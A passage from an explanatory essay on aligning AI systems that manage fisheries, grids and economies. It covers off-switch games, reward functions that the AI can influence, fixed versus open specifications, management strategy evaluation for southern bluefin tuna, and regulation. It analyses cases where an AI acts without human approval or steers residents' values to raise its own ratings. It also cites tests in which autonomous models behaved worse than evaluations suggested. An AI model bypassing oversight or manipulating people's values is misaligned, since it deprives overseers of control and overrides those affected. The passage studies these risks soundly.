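- If it lets a well-informed human decide, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The expected value is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving the switch alone. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, the human's decision would add nothing.

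Now let the human make the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, whether the action is good or bad. Letting the human decide is then worth $6 - 14\varepsilon$, which is better than switching off as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 43 per cent. The robot's confidence changes this limit considerably:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a human who never errs | Highest error rate at which asking is best | What the robot does above that rate |
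|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

*The Off-Switch Game* claims its result only for a human who is "not too irrational". *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty may not be sufficient, and too much can also be a problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between a robot that overrules people and one that asks so often that it is useless. Asking for approval is practical when a fisheries board sets one catch limit a year, but not when a power grid needs changes every five minutes.

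The assumption that humans are well informed is harder to rely on in complex adaptive systems. In the toy fishery with unreported landings, a catch limit that looked safe wiped out the fish stock in the fourteenth year. A board would probably have approved that limit, and the AI system would have learned from the approval that the limit was good. Deferring to people helps when the AI system has misunderstood what they want, but it helps much less when both the people and the system have missed a feedback effect.

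The protection also weakens over time if the AI system treats people's values as fixed. Suppose it gets one observation a year of how much people value something, with an error variance of 1. After 40 years it has reduced the variance of its estimate to 0.025 and has little reason left to ask. If the value drifts with a variance of 0.1 a year, an AI system that allows for the drift never gets its variance below about 0.27, so it still has a reason to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* considers a single exchange and leaves repeated ones to later work, although an AI system that manages a fishery for decades would face hundreds.

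Assistance games extend the idea beyond an off switch. The AI system models its uncertainty about what the human wants and reduces it through interaction, for instance by offering a fisheries board two catch limits and learning from the board's choice. This approach still assumes that the human has definite preferences and that learning about them doesn't change them.

### When the AI system changes the values that judge it

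A lake town lives from commercial fishing. The AI system that manages the lake can leave the fishery alone or turn the lake over to anglers. If it chooses angling, crews sell their boats, hotels open, and within a year most residents like the town better that way. The residents' yearly ratings are:

| Type of resident | Rating of commercial fishing | Rating of angling |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing town | 5 | −4 |
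| Angling town | 2 | 8 |

If each year is scored by the ratings people give at the time, ten years of fishing score 50. Ten years of angling score 68, with −4 in the first year and 8 in each of the other nine. An AI system that maximises satisfaction will therefore switch the town to angling, against the wishes of everyone who lived there at the start. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", because the system's actions change the target by which people later judge it.

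Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this problem. They extended the Markov decision process to

$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

where $S$ contains the states and $A$ the actions, as before. $\Theta$ contains the possible conditions $\theta$ of the person, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, so an action can change both. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. If no policy is best according to all the reward functions that the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. The lake town is an example, and no amount of data about the residents would remove the ambiguity.

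They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose ratings count. All eight have faults:

| Notion | Ratings that count | Choice for the town over ten years | Fault that Carroll and colleagues find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those people give at each moment | Angling | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those people give at the end | Angling | Ignores all earlier objections, so almost any influence can pay |
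| Initial reward | Those of people as they were at the start | Fishing | Locks in old values, may leave people unhappy, and can still change them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have given without the AI system | Fishing | Gives up on improving that natural course, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided that values develop as they would have without the AI system | Fishing | Often permits little except inaction |
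| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Fishing | Can still influence people, and makes the AI system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the declaration | Somebody has to decide, and the policy can still move people away from those values |
| ParetoUD | All of them, since no reachable version of the person may find the policy worse than inaction | Fishing | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

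Carroll and colleagues show that an AI system rewarded according to people's initial values can still influence them. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

What real-time reward favours also depends on the time horizon. In the lake town, it favours fishing with a three-year horizon, rates fishing and angling equally with four years, and favours angling with five or more. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two sets of values and a one-way change between them. They prove that if the long-run average rating is higher after the change than it could be without it, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough. A short horizon isn't a general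 solution, because it can miss delayed harms. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement today but loses trust later.

Most of the notions lead to fishing, but this doesn't count in their favour. The same numbers could describe a town that is content with a factory that poisons its lake, and that would come to value clean water after a clean-up. Five of the eight notions would then lead to keeping the factory. The mathematics can be identical while most people's judgement of the influence is reversed, so a formula based on the structure alone can't be used to tell good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own examples.

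Regular reviews don't solve the problem either. Reviewers who survey the residents of the angling town after five years will find them satisfied. Carroll and colleagues give the same warning about retraining a model of a person's preferences, since someone whose values have been locked in may express them again. Reviewers can detect the change if they also use ratings recorded before the AI system started. Ten years of angling score −40 by the original residents' ratings and 80 by the new residents' ratings, while ten years of fishing score 50 and 20 respectively. A disagreement this large shows that values have changed, and the reviewers can then ask how that happened and whether the people affected had a say.

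Carroll and colleagues assume that everybody's possible reward functions are known, and several of the notions require comparison with a policy of inaction, which is hard to define for an AI system that already runs an economy. They suggest that the model could be extended from one person to a society, but they haven't done it. In a real town, some of the change in opinion comes from people moving in and out, which again raises the question of whose interests count, including whether the crews who left should still have a vote.

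### The argument against fixed specifications

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes from problems like these that a fixed statement of values can't keep a capable, autonomous AI system reliably aligned. The argument combines three older problems in philosophy:

- Records of what people choose don't establish what they ought to choose.
- Some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common scale on which anyone could weigh them.
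- An AI system's own operation changes what the words in its goal mean. "Consent" may once have meant explicit approval, but it means less when users approve because the AI system has cultivated their trust.

Each problem has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that these remedies undermine one another. For example, designers can keep several objectives instead of combining them into one formula. But whenever the AI system acts, they must still decide how much each objective matters. Data on people's choices can't settle that, and the meaning of the objectives may change in the meantime.

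Spizzirri argues that a goal specification goes wrong at "closure", when it stops updating from the process it governs. Regular revision reduces closure but doesn't end it, because the AI system still optimises a fixed target between revisions. In Spizzirri's view, assistance games have a similar weakness, because the AI system is uncertain which utility function a person has but always assumes that the person has one.

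In an "open specification", the AI system's values keep developing while it operates. The system would interact with people who make moral judgements, experience the real consequences of its actions, take part in debates about values, and revise its concepts as well as its parameters. Continuous retraining doesn't count as open if the objective and the concepts stay the same.

The narrower claim, that a fixed goal alone is not enough, is well supported for AI systems that manage a society over decades. Spizzirri accepts that fixed goals are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, which would include a program that proposes catch limits to a board. The paper also cites tests by Lynch and colleagues in which AI models that could act independently behaved worse than ordinary evaluations had suggested. These tests are evidence that good behaviour may not carry over to new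 settings, but they don't show that a fixed goal was the cause.

The case against periodic revision is weaker. Canada's reviewers reconsidered how to measure underlying inflation and which shocks the Bank of Canada should wait out, and these are changes in concepts as well as numbers. Keeping the target fixed between reviews also lets people plan around it, a benefit the paper doesn't consider.

Openness also makes the problem of the lake town harder. If an AI system keeps learning its values from the residents, then after the first year it will be learning from people its own policy has changed. Spizzirri lists manipulation among the risks but expects them to be manageable, because people can observe how an AI system's values develop and intervene, as they do with children. But parents and psychologists can compare a child with millions of others, whereas a country has only one economy,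 and its people's values may have shifted before anyone notices.

Spizzirri thinks the strongest objection is that "open specification" only names a solution nobody has yet, and leaves the answer to five further papers. One difficulty is that somebody has to monitor the AI system's development, and their standards could become fixed too. For a fishery, the closest thing to open specification today is probably a board that can change the goal's categories as well as its numbers, and that also consults the people who have left the coast.

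## Checking the goal before and during use

A board can revise a bad goal, but it is better to find the fault before the goal damages the fish stock. Fisheries scientists have the most developed method for this, called management strategy evaluation. They test a harvest rule in simulated fisheries before anyone uses it in a real one, and they agree in advance when to stop trusting the rule. The International Whaling Commission pioneered the method in the late twentieth century. The rules tested so far are mostly short formulas, but the same test would work for an AI system's policy.

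### How management strategy evaluation works

1. Managers, scientists and the industry agree on performance measures, such as the average catch and the chance that the stock falls below a limit.
2. Scientists build several rival models of the fishery, called operating models. ICCAT's *BFT MSE Intersessional Meeting* (2019), from the body that manages Atlantic tuna, describes how to sort them. Models that are highly plausible and also change how the rules perform form the reference set. The robustness set contains plausible models that make little difference and unlikely ones that make a large difference.
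3. In each model, a computer generates survey data with realistic errors, applies the harvest rule to those data, removes the catch from the simulated stock and moves on to the next year. The rule never receives the true size of the stock.
4. Managers compare how the candidate rules trade one performance measure against another.
5. They adopt one rule in full, including the data it uses and how to analyse them.
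6. They define the exceptional circumstances in which they may set the rule aside.

The third step is a closed-loop simulation, in which the policy and the simulated system act on each other over many periods. The toy fishery used earlier can show what it produces. Suppose that the stock starts at 90,000 tonnes and that scientists try three rules in four versions of the fishery. The table gives the recorded yearly catch once the stock has settled:

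| Harvest rule | Basic model | With 2,000 tonnes of unreported landings | With a threshold | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 tonnes every year | 7,000 | 7,000 | Collapse | Collapse |
| 10% of the stock | 7,500 | 6,800 | Collapse | Collapse |
| 4% of the stock | 3,600 | 3,400 | 3,400 | Collapse |

A team with only the first two models would pick one of the first two rules. The third rule does best under the threshold model, but it gives up about half the catch if the real fishery has no threshold. The managers should decide how much catch to give up for that protection, because that is a value judgement. The last column shows that a rule can withstand each problem separately and still fail when they occur together.

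### Southern bluefin tuna

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna turned to this method because its members could not agree on the state of the stock or on a total catch. It adopted its first working rule in 2011 and replaced it in 2019 with the Cape Town Procedure. The current goal is at least an even chance that the stock's reproductive output will exceed 30 per cent of its original level by 2035.

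In 2019 the commission's scientists compared this goal with a stricter one, 35 per cent by 2040. CCSBT reports that the stricter goal would have rebuilt the stock by only two percentage points more, while reducing the catch over the rebuilding period by 30,000 to 36,000 tonnes, about two years' quota at the time. The scientists recommended the looser goal.

The rule calculates a new quota $Q$ from the old one:

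$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}}\,(1 + \Delta_{\text{catch rate}} + \Delta_{\text{adults}}) \times M_{\text{young}}$$

The first term depends on how many fish Japanese longline boats catch for a given amount of fishing. The second depends on the trend in the number of adults, which scientists estimate by using DNA to find parents, offspring and half-siblings among the fish they sample.

The multiplier $M_{\text{young}}$ depends on the number of two-year-olds. Scientists take tissue from young fish, release them and look for the same DNA in the next year's catch. In 2016 they sampled 2,952 fish. They then checked 15,389 caught fish and found 20 matches, which implies

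$$\frac{2{,}952 \times 15{,}389}{20} \approx 2.27 \text{ million}$$

An average between 1 and 2.6 million young fish leaves the quota unchanged. The multiplier cuts the quota by 28 per cent if the average is 20 per cent below that range, but raises it by only 5 per cent if the average is 20 per cent above. No single change may exceed 3,000 tonnes, and each quota normally lasts three years.

The stock has grown under these rules. CCSBT estimated the stock's reproductive output at 23 per cent of the original level in 2023 and at 28 per cent in 2026, with a range of 21 to 37 per cent. CCSBT now expects to reach the target by 2028 and has raised the yearly quota from 20,647 tonnes to 23,647 tonnes for 2027 to 2029. Nobody can say how much of the recovery the rules caused, because there is no second southern bluefin stock for comparison.

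An outside expert from the Pew Charitable Trusts called the procedure the "gold standard" for tuna, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin* (2025). The procedure sets only the total catch, so countries still have to negotiate their shares.

### When to set the rule aside

CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* tells scientists to check every year for exceptional circumstances, such as a measurement outside the range that covered 95 per cent of simulated results when they tested the quota rule. They also assess the stock in depth every three years and review the rule's performance every six. They judge how serious any exceptional circumstances are and can call for more data, start work on a new rule or recommend a different quota. The document warns against using this process for "tinkering" with quotas.

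For the latest quota, CCSBT (2025) reports that the scientists found exceptional circumstances because of changes to the gene-tagging programme and doubts about its future, but agreed to use the rule anyway. An Australian paper, *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (2025), also found that the latest catch rate was at the edge of the tested range, partly because of high estimates for areas where nobody had fished. The paper rated the danger to the stock as low but the effect on the quota as high, because the catch rate was the main reason for the recommended increase. CCSBT (2025) notes that the quota calculation used a revised version of the catch-rate series.

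In 2026 the scientists declared the 2025 catch rate an exceptional circumstance too. They kept the quota because the unexpected catch rate suggested there were more fish. This seems defensible, since the new quota is about 73 per cent of the largest sustainable catch estimated in the 2026 assessment. But the catch rate was outside the tested conditions, and it raised the quota more than any other measurement did. The assessment is only a partly independent check, because scientists used the same family of models to test the rule.

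### A rule that failed before anyone used it

CCSBT's first attempt failed because of unreported landings, the same feedback effect that destroyed the toy fishery. *The management procedure* (Basson, Polacheck and Davies, 2007) recounts that scientists recommended a rule in 2005 after five years of work. Later reviews of the Japanese market and Australian tuna farms indicated that longline boats had landed large unreported catches for at least 15 years. *Salvaged pearls*, a published account of the attempt, reports that the commission had already adopted the rule in principle.

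The tests assumed that historic catches had been reported without error. The scientists knew they should test the rules against errors in the catch records, but left them out because they could not agree on how to do it. Comparing many candidate rules did not help, because every rule relied on catch rates from the same unverified Japanese logbooks.

Basson and colleagues still considered a tested rule the best basis for scientific advice, but only if someone verifies the data it uses. CCSBT has since corrected the omission. It says the models used to test the Cape Town Procedure include plausible amounts of illegal and unreported fishing.

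### What a simulation can show about a goal

If the models are right, simulation can show what a goal leads to. For example, it can show that two goals that sound different produce nearly the same catch, or that a small change in a target reduces the catch by thousands of tonnes. But it can reveal the harm a feedback effect would cause only if at least one model includes that effect or something that acts like it.

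Modellers can sometimes include an effect without understanding its cause. ICCAT's *Meeting of SWGSM* (2026) reports possible links between the number of young albacore and the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure. The links were too uncertain to support a specific climate scenario, so scientists tested the rules against general changes in the number of young fish. As in worst-case planning, this test doesn't depend on what causes the bad years. But it doesn't cover a change that also corrupts the data, as unreported landings do.

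An ordinary evaluation can also choose only among rules that someone has already written, as Montealegre-Mora and colleagues point out. Machine learning can search a far larger set, but Goodhart's law then applies, and the search can favor rules that score well because of errors in the operating models. Developers should therefore train the AI system on some operating models and keep others for the final test. If they adjust the system after each failure in that test, the reserved models gradually become training models too.

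The simulated world can also be too simple to test what matters. In *Large Legislative Models*, Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024) replaced everything that the AI Economist's tax planner could observe with a fixed list of ones. The planner's performance didn't change, which implies that fixed tax rates can be optimal in that economy. A good score there is little evidence that a planner would respond well to a recession. The comparison used only three training runs, but any developer could easily remove an input in the same way to see whether it matters.

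### Do simulated people respond as real people do?

Testing an economic policy requires simulated people, such as the workers that language models played in the LLM Economist. Their responses help estimate the policy's effects only if real people would respond in much the same way.

Two validation studies from 2025 give reason for doubt. In *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, Gao, Lee and colleagues had language models play a game in which each player asks for an amount between 11 and 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. The game measures how far people think ahead about each other's choices, as taxpayers and traders do. Nearly all the methods the researchers tried failed to reproduce the spread of human answers.

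In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues gave language models detailed information about real survey participants and asked the models to answer as those people would. Across 19 studies, the correlation between a person's answers and the model's averaged only about 0.2. The models' answers also varied less than people's. This matters for policy because a small minority can decide the result. If 5 per cent of skippers would hide part of their catch under a strict limit, a simulated fleet of nearly average skippers may contain none of them.

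Errors about individuals may cancel out in an average, and a planner often needs only the average response. But neither study tested how people adapt to a policy over several years, which is the question here. A better test would use a real tax change that happened after the language model's training data ended, since the model may otherwise reproduce the outcome from that data. The simulated response should also be recorded before anyone looks at the real one. Until such tests succeed, simulated people are more useful for suggesting feedback effects to add to a planner's model than for estimating the size of those effects.

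### Checks during operation

Once the AI system is in use, the real fishery can reveal effects that every model left out. The times in this table come from examples explained below it:

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Time needed when effects are slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators kept out of the reward | Harm to things the goal omits | Harm that nobody measures | Until the harm exceeds measurement error |
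| Predictions recorded in advance | Any effect that changes a measured quantity | The cause | About five years |
| Staged rollout with comparison areas | Effects missing from the forecast, even in unusual years | Effects that spread between areas or need full scale | About four years |
| Logs | What the AI system received and did before a failure | Anything outside its data | None, once somebody starts looking |

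CCSBT does a full stock assessment every three years to check whether the stock is recovering, but keeps it out of the rule that calculates the quota. The rule's three inputs all concern tuna, so it can't respond to harm to seabirds. In 2026 the commission agreed to treat thirteen seabird species as priorities because of the effects of longline fishing, although extra measures in high-risk areas are voluntary for now.

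An indicator stops being independent if operators keep retraining the AI system until the indicator improves, because they have then added it to the goal without writing it down.

Recording predictions in advance, as adaptive management does, can reveal an unknown effect in time to act. In the toy fishery, the manager expects the stock to stay at 50,000 tonnes. With a survey error of 10 per cent, 95 per cent of surveys should fall between about 40,000 and 60,000 tonnes. With the unreported landings, the true stock falls below that range in the fifth year, nine years before it runs out. Averaging the surveys would typically reveal the fall about a year sooner. The manager has to record the forecast before the surveys arrive because it is easy to explain a decline afterwards.

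Comparison areas separate the AI system's effect from that of the weather. Suppose an AI system sets the fishing limits on 15 lakes, chosen at random from 30, and people continue to set them on the other 15. If fish stocks differ by about 20 per cent between lakes for unrelated reasons, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of 7 per cent. If the AI system's limits caused a loss of 4 per cent a year, the loss would exceed two standard errors in the fourth year. However, if the AI system sets stricter limits and anglers move to the other lakes, stocks there will fall and make the AI system look better than it is. A central bank can't use this check, because an economy has only one policy interest rate.

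### Stopping rules

A stopping rule states which result will suspend the AI system and what will replace it. Managers often intend to return to the previous policy, but this can fail near a threshold. In the earlier fishery with a threshold, yearly surveys would need about 45 years to confirm the slow decline that follows a rise in the catch from 3,800 to 4,000 tonnes. Returning to 3,800 tonnes would have stopped working about 15 years before that, although closing the fishery would still work. Managers should therefore test the replacement policy from the condition the managed system is likely to be in when the stopping rule is triggered.

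In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue for acting before the information is complete. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread and may be useless by the time the evidence is good. The argument is strong when stopping the AI system does little harm and can be reversed, as in a pilot on a few lakes. It is weaker when a power grid already depends on the system, because a sudden stop could itself make the grid fail.

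Kolt and colleagues also observe that prominent frameworks for governing AI allow revision without saying what information should prompt it. They think this may not be a flaw, since detailed rules can't anticipate everything. CCSBT takes a middle approach, giving a numerical range for what counts as surprising but leaving the size of any quota cut to the scientists' judgement.

### What utilities and regulators do in 2026

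On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission began an inquiry by ordering electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the utilities must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks. The uses known so far include predicting outages, modelling electricity consumption and inspecting equipment. A list of uses doesn't show what each system optimises, so the commission would learn more if every entry also gave the system's objective, its limits and who chose them.

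Even a complete list may not help after a failure. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert saying that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". If this one person's judgement is right, a utility that had an outage couldn't tell whether its AI system had a bad goal, bad data or poor training. CCSBT's quota is much easier to check, since anyone with the three sets of data can repeat the calculation.

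The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act will require suppliers of such systems to manage risks throughout the system's life, document how it works, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and monitor it after sale. Organisations that use these systems will have to assign trained people to oversee them and keep the logs for a suitable period of at least six months. A program that only chooses the cheapest power stations may fall outside the high-risk definition, even though its goal affects the whole grid.

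These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Six months of logs may be enough to investigate a blackout, but not an effect that takes five years to show up. The operator of a slow system would need to keep logs for at least as long as the system's slowest known feedback takes to appear.

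### Judging an AI system by the distribution of its outcomes

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes a general test for AI systems that act under uncertainty. A computer runs each candidate policy in many simulated futures, varying the conditions and the weights on people's values. A policy is admissible only if its chance of breaking a limit and its average loss in the worst cases both stay below set levels. The AI system chooses the admissible policy with the highest average utility. If no policy is admissible, it passes the decision to a person or does nothing.

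In the paper's example, conditions start out normal and have a 2 per cent chance of turning bad for good at each of 20 steps. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 per normal step and a conservative one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per bad step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when the bad conditions begin. The limit is a total of −40. These are the results of 200,000 runs per policy:

| Result | Aggressive policy | Conservative policy |
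|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 8.75 | 8.87 |
| Chance of a total of −40 or worse | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of runs | 47.4 | 37.6 |

Duffey rejects the aggressive policy because of its bad outcomes, but it also has the lower average, so someone who looked only at averages would reject it too. The example would be more convincing if the aggressive policy earned 1.25 per normal step. Its average would then rise to about 9.6 while its chance of breaking the limit stayed at 7.8 per cent, and someone who looked only at averages would choose the wrong policy.

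The example varies only the conditions, although varying the values is the more unusual part of the proposal. Suppose the right weight for fishing crews is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and anglers get the rest. One policy gives crews a benefit of 10 and anglers nothing, and another gives each group 4.5. The policies' average scores are 5 and 4.5, the same as if each group had a weight of 0.5 from the start, so averaging over the possible weights adds no information. Their worst scores are 1 and 4.5, and only these show how badly the first policy does if anglers matter more. Somebody still has to choose which weights to include and how low a worst score is acceptable.

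Management strategy evaluation has long been used to judge harvest rules by the spread of their outcomes across competing models. Duffey adds varied values, a check before each action, and a record that lets others replay the decision. All three would be useful for an AI system that manages a grid or a fishery, but the paper doesn't test them on such a system.

Duffey accepts that every result depends on the simulated futures, and asks developers to report how they built them. The paper's confidence interval for the 7.8 per cent is only about 0.2 points wide because it reflects only the number of runs. If bad conditions were twice as likely at each step, the figure would be 15 per cent. Duffey suggests treating results from a poorly calibrated simulator as bounds under the stated assumptions. But if the simulator omits a feedback effect, the real risk can lie far outside those bounds.
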